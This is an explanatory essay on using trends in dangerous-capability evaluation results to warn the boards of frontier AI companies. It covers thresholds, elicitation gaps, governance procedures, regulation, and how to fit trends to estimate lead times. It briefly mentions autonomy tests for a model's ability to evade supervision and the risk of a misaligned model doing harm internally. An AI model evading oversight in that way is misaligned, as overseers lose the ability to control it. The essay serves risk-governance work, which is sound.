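# Trends in dangerous-capability evaluations as early warning for the boards of frontier AI companies

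## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and why would its trend matter to a board?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as guiding a beginner through growing a pathogen or breaking into a defended computer network. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, run these tests on major new models and report the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the release. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues gave an early statement of the idea in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), arguing that developers must be able to identify dangerous capabilities and that the findings should inform how a company trains, releases and secures its models.

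A result of this kind describes one model at one date. Another model will follow within months and will probably be stronger, so the company's directors need to know whether they can read the results from successive models as a trend and use that trend as a warning.

### What companies test for

Four domains recur in the published tests: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research, and autonomy. Automated AI research is included because a model that can do the work of the company's own researchers could speed up progress towards every other dangerous capability. Autonomy covers a model's ability to act for long stretches without supervision and, in the worst case, to evade it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rulebook for severe risks, adds harmful manipulation on an exploratory basis.

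A model can be at different levels in different domains. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, treats the new models as High (the level below Critical in OpenAI's scheme) for cyberattack and for biology and chemistry, but not for what the company calls AI self-improvement.

### Question sets, agent tasks and trials with beginners

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, published in February 2025, reports results on 350 virology questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. With web access and before OpenAI added its safety measures, the model answered 62% correctly, and every model in the comparison beat the average human baseline. The questions test knowledge, and someone who knows why a culture died may still be unable to keep one alive.

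In an agent task, the tester gives the model a goal and tools in a computer environment, then scores whether it reaches the goal. Cyber testing often uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a secret string in a deliberately vulnerable system. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a much longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. No earlier model had completed it.

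Uplift trials measure how much a model helps beginners with a task. Researchers split the beginners into two groups, give one the model and the other only conventional resources, and compare their success at the same task. Anthropic included two such trials in its system card for Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario, alongside automated tests and sessions in which experts probed the model by hand.

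*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how companies use these tests to support different arguments for safety. A company may argue that the new model scores below an older one that it has already judged safe. It may argue that the model cannot help a beginner overcome a particular obstacle to making a weapon, such as a lack of laboratory skill. Or it may simulate most of the steps in an attack and show that the model gives little help. Comparing benchmark scores takes days. Testing for a particular obstacle takes up to a couple of weeks, sometimes longer. Simulating an attack takes so many resources that the Forum doubts it can be done for every model.

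A trend needs many comparable results, and most of these come from cheap tests, because the trials that most closely resemble real harm are run only occasionally. A chart for directors will therefore mostly show results from question sets and agent tasks, and someone will have to explain what those scores imply about real harm.

### Thresholds, elicitation and indicators

A score means little to a board until the company has decided what level requires action. A *capability threshold* is a level of capability, set by the company in advance, at which it must strengthen its safeguards or make a formal decision. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it treated the system as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system met this definition.

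The threshold is described in words and the test result is a percentage, so deciding whether a result meets the threshold takes judgement. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that nobody can yet reliably predict how a given gain on a benchmark will translate into real-world ability. Google therefore sets an "alert threshold" below the level it considers dangerous, intended to give warning when a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The deliberate gap between the two levels is called a *safety buffer*. Google may test more often, or move the alert threshold, if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer has become too thin. Estimating that rate requires a trend, because a single result can't show how fast capabilities are improving.

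Once a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff and outside experts assess how close it is to the dangerous level, and their findings shape a response plan. This is an example of *escalation*, which means passing a matter to a higher level of the company for a decision or starting a prepared response.

*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. When a second team gave the same model a better arrangement of tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's measured score and what it could do with better elicitation.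 Because of this gap, OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound.

A *key risk indicator* is a quantity that a company measures and reports regularly because a change in it signals a change in risk. Corporate risk managers have long used the term. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI and pairs each risk indicator with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. In the paper's fictional example, the risk indicator is a model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. If the score reaches 60%, the company must hold its security at a stated level to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage under 1%. The risk the company will tolerate and the model's capability level together determine the minimum strength of the safeguards. If the company cannot reach that strength, it must pause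 development until it can.

Campos and colleagues admit that such links are hard to establish with current methods. The pairing is still useful to a board, because directors cannot tell from a rising capability trend alone whether the company is keeping up with it.

Risk managers also separate leading indicators, which move before the harm, from lagging ones, which record it afterwards. A count of real attacks in which criminals used a model is a lagging indicator; Campos and colleagues would have companies draw such counts from usage logs after release. A capability score leads, since a model must be able to help with an attack before anyone can use it for one. (Capability is only one thing to watch. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) the reviewers gave an earlier version of Google's framework half marks for risk tracking, because it followed capability levels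 and nothing else.)

Even a capability score comes late, because by the time a finished model passes the test, the capability is already on the company's servers. The Frontier Model Forum describes earlier signals, including how well a model predicts scientific text during training and partial credit on tasks it cannot yet complete. For example, no model before Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack, but counting completed steps could have shown earlier models getting closer.

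### One reading or many

Suppose a town has a flood wall four metres high. Someone who reads the river gauge once and finds the water at 3.1 metres learns only that the town is dry. With hourly readings of 2.5, 2.7, 2.9 and 3.1 metres, they can also tell that the water will reach the top of the wall in four and a half hours if it keeps rising at 20 centimetres an hour.

A pass on a dangerous-capability evaluation means that, as far as the testers could tell, the model has not reached the threshold. A series of results may also indicate how long that will remain true. In late 2025, for example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card* placed the model below the High threshold in cybersecurity but said that the company expected models to cross it in the near future. On December 10, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that scores on capture-the-flag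 challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and said that the company was planning as though each new model could reach High. Eight weeks later, on February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). It applied that classification as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). February 5 is therefore the date of a decision, and the capability itself may have arrived earlier or later.

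A table of passes and fails also doesn't show how clear each pass was. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers in AI research and was "on the expected trendline". It also judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models.

### When a trend is early warning

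*Lead time* is the estimated time between now and the date on which a model reaches a capability threshold. *Mitigation time* is the time a company needs to detect the change, decide, and put the required safeguards in place. A trend is early warning only if

lead time > mitigation time.

In the flooded town, the lead time at the last reading was four and a half hours. If the townspeople need six hours to lay sandbags, that reading came too late. They should have started two hours earlier, when the gauge stood at 2.7 metres and six and a half hours remained. The calculation is less exact for AI models because their scores don't rise as steadily as the water, but it still compares the time remaining with the time needed to prepare.

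OpenAI's warnings about biology gave months of notice. In February 2025 it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it was stepping up its safeguards. In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* still described the High threshold as one that upcoming models would reach.

The Critical threshold for cyberattack went differently. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI's newest models were at High. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of testing its next model, Astra, it could not rule out Critical. It mentioned no earlier forecast, so there was no public lead time. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met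 the threshold and reported that it had delayed parts of development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. Some of the pauses in training followed a separate security incident, so those weeks are only a rough measure of how long mitigation took. Still, OpenAI needed more time to prepare than it had, and it had to pause some work to get it.

A company that is willing to stop can often do the same, at a commercial cost. The case for forecasting is therefore weaker when the danger is misuse by the public, because criminals cannot misuse a model through a service that the company has not opened. The case is stronger when the danger is a model acting autonomously, because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, training a misaligned model or using it internally could do the damage before any release. The model could also be stolen before release.

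Mitigation time also varies with the safeguard. Google recommends much tighter security for a model that could fully automate its research teams than for one that could greatly assist cyberattacks, and Campos and colleagues note that robust containment takes a long time to build. Two months' warning might be ample time to add a misuse filter but far too little to rebuild a data centre's security.

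### Two positions

One position is that even a rough trend gives directors time that a pass-or-fail test does not. Google DeepMind (2024) hoped to gain such time, and promised in the first version of its framework to run its tests often enough to have notice before a model reached a threshold. On this view, the forecast has to be good enough to start slow work early, but need not be accurate to the month. Starting early wastes little if the work is on safeguards the company will need anyway.

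The opposing position is that scores are too noisy, too dependent on elicitation and too prone to jumps for a board to act on. Barnett and Thiergart, who make a large part of this case, argue that precursors give warning only if a measurable lesser ability appears before the dangerous one and evaluators catch it in time. The gap may be smaller than expected, so that the dangerous ability arrives between two rounds of testing, or a single breakthrough may produce both abilities at once. Other sources share part of the doubt. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability and tend to underestimate the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members run the tests, advises treating projections of future capability as "indicative only".

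*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) offers a reply to Barnett and Thiergart, which is to treat the results as lower bounds and keep conservative safety margins. This works fairly well when the direction of the error is known. If every score in a series is too low by about the same amount, the model will reach the threshold sooner than the trend implies, and the company can move its forecast date earlier. The approach works less well if elicitation improves from one test to the next, because the slope then reflects both better models and better testing. It works even less well against a jump of unknown size.

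Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluations can indicate the latest point at which a company must act, so the remaining dispute is about how large the errors are compared with the time to spare. If mitigation takes six weeks, a forecast that gives a year's warning can be wrong by several months and still be useful, but one that gives eight weeks' warning becomes useless if it is off by more than two weeks.

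## What evaluation results do boards receive now, and what can they decide?

A forecast that gives months of warning is useful only if it reaches people who can act on it. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, executives or internal councils decide whether a model is safe enough to build and release, and directors have at most a supervisory role. The companies differ in what they promise to show directors and whether directors see it before or after the decision.

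### How a Risk Report reaches Anthropic's board

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risk. Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report covers every model the company offers to the public. It also covers any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Risk Reports also go further than system cards because Anthropic must assess the overall risk and explain why it chose to go ahead.

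Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft a report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. Once they approve the report, they must promptly send it, with their decisions and the internal comments, to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose members have no financial stake in the company.

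Directors therefore normally receive the evidence after the executives have decided. But they also receive the staff's criticisms, so they can see where staff found the argument weak.

A report needs explicit approval from both the board and the trust only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the case for going ahead. A marginal-risk argument is that a company's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. Suppose Anthropic's specialists conclude that a new model could help a small team build a weapon, and the executives want to release it anyway because two rivals already sell equally capable models. The executives would need approval from both bodies. If they argued instead that their safeguards kept the absolute risk low, they could release it on their own authority and tell the directors afterwards, even if that argument was weaker.

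The information can also be old. A Risk Report describes the company's models as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may be six months away, so the latest report can be about seven months out of date. Anthropic partly makes up for this by publishing extra analyses between reports. It does so when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. It also promises the trust regular briefings on training, capability evaluations and safeguards. The policy contains no matching promise to the board, although management may brief directors anyway.

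In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to prioritize frequency over quality. Trends based on these assessments will therefore have fewer data points, though each will probably be more reliable.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, a 186-page document, describes the company's models as of July 15 and includes results that could be used to track a trend. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi highlights a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. On a general capability index, however, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. By thezvi's reckoning, that is about a month's progress, and probably an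 underestimate. A director with both sets of figures would have seen a much larger gain over Mythos 5 on the research test than on the general index.

Anthropic's section on misalignment covers only the risks from present models, including the ways they could make future models misaligned. As thezvi points out, such a report could also project the risk from future models and show where the company's preparations are on pace. One limitation Anthropic lists for its analysis is that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

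METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had access to a private version of the report and other unpublished data when it reviewed the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, about 16 weeks after the date it covers, so if the models had crossed the threshold, the warning came late.

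The policy would make some outside reviews faster. In a full external review, the reviewer receives the report within a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic must commission such a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can ask for a review at any time, but according to thezvi it had not done so for the August report. Even a review that keeps to the timetable can reach directors weeks after the report. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the outside review first, which would let directors read it together with the report.

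### What Anthropic's directors can stop

The policy gives the board no special procedure for halting a release or a training run. The directors don't strictly need one, because Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law puts a company's management under the direction of its board. They could order a halt, or replace a chief executive who refused.

The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned public share sale. Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors had reached that majority when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. After the share sale, a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The trust could replace directors who ignored a warning, but this remedy is slow when the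 lead time is a few weeks.

The directors have more direct control over the thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. It revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May and the one for automated research in July. Such a revision can lengthen or shorten the lead time even if the models' capabilities haven't changed, so directors asked to approve one would need to see the forecast date under both the old and new definitions. Thezvi expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, Anthropic or another leading developer will change the threshold or find another way around it.

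Executives can stop work without waiting for the board. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive also delayed the start of the next model's main training by at least six weeks (Amodei, 2026). The company's policy lets it take such steps whenever it thinks them appropriate. The harder case for a board is when the executives want to continue but the evidence suggests that they should not.

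### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's directors have more explicit power over releases. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and proposed safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, can review the decision and demand whatever reports it needs, and the board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

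In September 2024 OpenAI promised that management would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models before their release, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns. A year later, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation, the settlement with Delaware's attorney general gave the committee authority to halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee can therefore act on a forecast as well as a test result. This authority covers only releases, so to stop a training run the directors would have to rely on the board's general power to overrule management.

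Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and its Frontier Safety Framework gives the main decisions to internal councils. In the February 2025 version, a body such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council was responsible for approving the response plan that followed an alert. Google could make a model with a dangerous capability generally available only after the appropriate body had judged the safety case (the written argument that the safeguards were sufficient) adequate. Alphabet's directors have the same general authority as any other board, but that version gave them no part in either decision and did not guarantee that they would hear of an alert.

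SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in late 2025, with governance as one of four headings. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without solving open research problems. Nearly all the companies set no numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate and named no capability level at which they would pause development. Some of the frameworks have since changed, including Anthropic's, which the company rewrote in February 2026.

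### What governments require

In the United States, the pressure on boards comes from a voluntary agreement that is "morally binding" but not enforceable in court. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that its commitments leave room for later federal legislation.

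In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, which is also the target date for an independent board committee to meet. The committee would give directors a regular place to discuss trends in evaluation results, but it could meet by the deadline and see only a pass-or-fail summary of the latest model.

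The accord may improve directors' information in another way. Amodei says it favours steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside a company with access like an employee's. An evaluator who sees results as they come in could tell a board about a change within days, whereas METR's comments on the July models appeared in November.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a forecast. The July 2025 Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it. Its safety chapter has each company define "systemic risk tiers" in its own framework, based at least partly on what a model can do. The company must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model above the highest tier that any of its models has already reached.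 It may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other developers. It must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

This is a lead time with an uncertainty range, and companies that have signed the Code can't argue that such an estimate is impossible to produce. The estimate is part of the safety framework that the company sends to the EU's AI Office. The Code also expects a board committee or another suitable independent body to oversee how the company manages these risks, but it doesn't require the company to show that body the estimate. Unless something undermines the framework, the company has to reassess it only once a year, so the estimate may go without an update while the company releases several new models.

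### Who has to show directors a forecast?

Anthropic's list of required contents for a Risk Report includes evaluation results for each model, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk from each threat, and whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold. A part called "looking forward" covers plans for monitoring and reducing the risks. The list does not include earlier models' scores on the same tests, a rate of improvement, or the date the company expects to reach the next threshold.

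An earlier version of the policy, in effect from October 2024, went further by requiring Anthropic's teams to estimate informally how more computing power and further research would change a model's performance on the same tasks. The company's first policy had called for tests with a sixfold safety buffer, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its record of policy changes that the evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish that buffer. Its techniques could not give confident predictions, so staff relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic considered the danger minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

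OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 set out an even more ambitious plan, in which a dedicated team would forecast changes in catastrophic risk and send a monthly report to the advisory group, the executives and the board. Under the April 2025 version, it is up to the directors' committee to demand the reports it wants.

Securities law has led to at least one forecast that directors could hardly miss. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic first told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated AI research. On November 10 it told them that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A majority of a company's directors must sign such a registration statement, so Anthropic's board will have known about the warning. But the warning was in a document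 written for investors and gave no range of dates.

Of these documents, only the EU Code requires a dated forecast, and it does not require anyone to show that forecast to directors. The company frameworks described here require results for current models, or give directors the right to ask for more. Directors may well see trend charts anyway, since a board can request any paper it likes. None of the three companies routinely publishes its board papers or minutes. The redacted Risk Report shows outsiders part of what Anthropic's directors received in August, but not what management told them about it or what they asked. OpenAI and Google do not regularly publish an equivalent.

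## How is a series of scores turned into a trend and a lead time?

To forecast for its directors when a threshold will be reached, a company has to put its test results on one scale, fit a trend to them, and calculate when the trend will cross the threshold. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to choose a scale on which progress is steady enough to extrapolate, and to find where on that scale the danger begins.

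### Why percentages make poor trends

OpenAI's score on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. A straight line through those two results reaches 100% about six weeks later and an impossible 125% by February. Scores actually flatten near the top of the range because few questions remain that the models can't answer, and a director may mistake this for a sign that the models have stopped improving.

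A test that is too hard also hides progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2. Both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

Most benchmarks stop being useful within months or a few years, so testers keep replacing them. Each replacement can cause a *series break*, a change in test, grading or method that makes new scores not comparable with old ones. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines seven models that METR measured on two versions of its time-horizon test, which estimates how long a task a model can complete. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Anyone who joined the two series would therefore see growth speed up by a fifth at the switch, even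 if the models were improving at the same rate as before. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) of 1.02 to 1.39. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in growth between the versions would take about 31 models measured on both.

A company can prepare for a break in the series by running several old models, with scores spread across the old range, on the new test before it retires the old one. It should also record the prompts, tools, computing budget and grader for every test, since a change in any of these can change the score even when the model stays the same.

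### One scale for many tests

Schools face a similar problem when two groups of students sit papers of different difficulty. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, deals with it by estimating the ability of each student and the difficulty of each paper together. The research group Epoch AI uses it to combine many benchmarks into a public scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

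expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and e is the constant 2.718. The test's steepness, a, is how sharply scores rise as capability passes D. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML, with a steepness of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a steepness of 0.21. A model's capability has to rise by about 35 points to take its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and by about 13 points to do the same on ARC-AGI.

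The table shows an invented example with two models and three tests, all of steepness 0.1.

| | Test A (difficulty 130) | Test B (difficulty 145) | Test C (difficulty 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X (capability 140) | 73% | 38% | 12% |
| Model Y (capability 155) | 92% | 73% | 38% |

Model Y is 15 points more capable than model X. That improvement raises the score by 19 percentage points on test A, 35 on test B and 26 on test C. A third model, 15 points more capable than Y, would score 98% on test A, a gain of only six percentage points.

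The formula also works when models have taken different tests. Suppose model X never took test C and model Y never took test A, but both took test B. X scored 38% on B, which means X is 5 points below the test's difficulty. Y scored 73%, which means Y is 10 points above it, so the models are 15 points apart. Y scored 38% on test C, so C is 5 points above Y, and X scored 73% on test A, so A is 10 points below X. The company can now compare A with C, although neither model took both.

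Nobody knows the difficulties or the steepness in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding ten points to every model and every test would fit the scores equally well. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A company with its own scale would need to keep the same reference models from one report to the next, or its numbers could shift even if the test scores had not changed.

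A score measures a model's ability most precisely when it is about 50%. A reply to *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains this with the "information curve" from item response theory, which shows how precisely a question measures ability at each level. By the standard formula, a score of 98% carries about a thirteenth as much information as a score of 50%. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

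Most models score close to zero on the newest and hardest tests, and Ho and colleagues think this makes their method somewhat overestimate how difficult those tests are. If a company defines its threshold as a score on one of them, the threshold will look further away than it is.

A single capability number also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark, and lower on one that uses images, than their general level predicted. A company worried about biological weapons could use the same method to build a separate scale from biology tests alone, but it would need enough models that had taken several of the same tests. It would also have to choose the tests carefully, because entering two similar halves of one test as separate tests would count that test twice and skew the scale towards the skill it measures.

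### Fitting the line

After placing each model on the scale, the company decides which ones to include in the trend. Ho and colleagues included only frontier models, meaning those that were more capable than any existing model when they were released. On their scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

A trend meant to warn directors should follow the company's own strongest model, released or not. Each model's date should be the day the company first had it, because it could be stolen or misused internally from then on. Using release dates instead moves each point later by the time the company held that model back, which makes the forecast date later too.

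The horizontal axis can also show training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises by roughly the same amount each time compute doubles. By their central estimate, quadrupling compute without improving methods would add about 0.23 units, or five months of the frontier trend. Better methods added about another 0.3 units a year, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5.

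Plotting scores against date combines the effects of larger computing budgets and better methods in one line. This is simpler, but it works only while both keep improving at their usual pace. A company about to train an unusually large model should expect it to score above the line, and can estimate by how much because it knows its own plans. Outsiders usually can't, since Costa found no public compute estimate for 19 of 27 closed models (those whose developers keep the trained model private), including all those in the sample from 2026.

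The lead time also depends on the shape of the fitted line. When Ho and colleagues allowed their trend to bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024, with a slope of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. A threshold one unit above the current frontier would be reached in 22 months on the single straight line and in 17 months at the slope after the bend. A more flexible curve would fit past results more closely, but with a dozen models it may bend to fit one odd result, and the error then grows with every month of extrapolation.

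A straight-line forecast has done fairly well in one hard case. Ho and colleagues calculated what it would have predicted in September 2024, just before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They chose that date because it was about the worst possible for the forecast. The predictions for the following year were only slightly too low.

Every such forecast needs a *prediction interval*, the range where a future model is likely to score. It is easy to confuse with a confidence interval for the trend, which covers only the uncertainty in the line and not the scatter of individual models around it. Suppose a company has nine models, spaced three months apart, with a typical scatter of 2 points. For a forecast six months ahead, the 95% confidence interval is about 4 points either side of the line, and the 95% prediction interval is about 6. If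 the trend rises by 14 points a year, 6 points is about five months of progress.

Directors who want to know what the next model might be able to do need the wider range, although even that range assumes that the slope stays the same.

### From the line to a date

The lead time is the distance to the threshold divided by the speed of approach:

lead time = (threshold − current level) / slope

An invented company sets its threshold at a score of 75% on test C. By the logistic formula, a model scores 75% when its capability is 11 points above the test's difficulty, so the threshold is a capability of 171. The company's best model is at 160, and its trend rises by 14 points a year, so the lead time is 11/14 of a year, or about 9.4 months. If the company needs six months to put its safeguards in place, it has more than three months to spare.

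Now suppose that the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, which is 164, and that the pace has doubled to 28 points a year. The lead time is then 7/28 of a year, or three months. The table shows the effect of each error alone and of both together.

| True level | True slope (points a year) | Lead time | Against six months of mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 14 | 9.4 months | 3.4 months to spare |
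| 164 | 14 | 6.0 months | nothing to spare |
| 160 | 28 | 4.7 months | 1.3 months short |
| 164 | 28 | 3.0 months | 3 months short |

The lead time is calculated by dividing by the slope, so overestimating the slope changes it more than underestimating the slope by the same amount. If the estimate of 14 is off by 7, the lead time is either 6.3 months at a slope of 21, about three months shorter than estimated, or 18.9 months at a slope of 7, more than nine months longer.

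The company can also use a simulation to estimate the range of likely lead times. It draws thousands of pairs of level and slope at random from the values it thinks plausible, and calculates a lead time from each pair. Suppose the errors follow bell curves, with a standard deviation (a typical error) of 2 points for the level and 3 points a year for the slope. The median lead time is still 9.4 months, nine in ten results lie between 5.9 and 15.6 months, and about 5% are shorter than the six months the company needs. If the standard deviations are 3 and 5 instead, nine in ten results lie between 4.5 and 24.3 months, and 15% are too short.

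The extra uncertainty moves the late end of the range by almost nine months and the early end by only one and a half. A director could easily read the second range as better news than the first, although the chance of being caught unprepared has almost tripled. The average is also misleading, because a few draws have a slope so close to zero that they put the threshold decades away, which pulls the average up. The middle result and the two ends of the range are safer to report.

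The lead time starts on the date of the test. If the results are already five months old when directors read the 9.4-month forecast, the directors have 4.4 months left. Scores also rise in steps, as each new model is finished. If the company finishes one every three months and each scores 3.5 points higher than the last, the model at nine months scores 170.5, just under the threshold, and the one at twelve months scores 174, well over it.

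### Anthropic's sixfold margin

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, was meant to prevent this kind of overshoot. The company measured distance from the dangerous level in *effective compute*, roughly the amount of computation it would have taken to train an equally capable model without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning while the model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. The margin was wider than the fourfold step so that training could safely continue while staff ran the tests. Before each training run, the company would also forecast the new model's capabilities, including the chance that it would reach the next safety level, to inform people such as the executives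 or the board.

A margin in compute becomes a lead time once someone supplies a growth rate:

time in years = ln(6) / ln(yearly growth factor)

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic uses ninefold growth a year as an example of a normal pace and 81-fold as an example of a doubled one. A sixfold margin lasts about 9.8 months at the first rate and 4.9 months at the second. In October 2024, Anthropic estimated that actual growth from 2018 to early 2024 averaged about 35-fold a year, a rate at which the same margin lasts about six months. Anthropic got that estimate by multiplying 4.2 for larger training runs by 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training. The factor of 3 was an informal guess.

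The findings of Ho and colleagues offer a rough check. Six times as much compute corresponds to about 0.3 units on their scale, or six and a half months of the frontier trend. But they estimated the effect of compute from three families of Llama models, and the separate estimates range from about five months to eight.

Part of the margin could also disappear between tests. Suppose a model came just short of raising the alarm, and a large training run then increased effective compute fourfold before the next test. Only a factor of 1.5 would remain, which is about six weeks at 35-fold growth a year.

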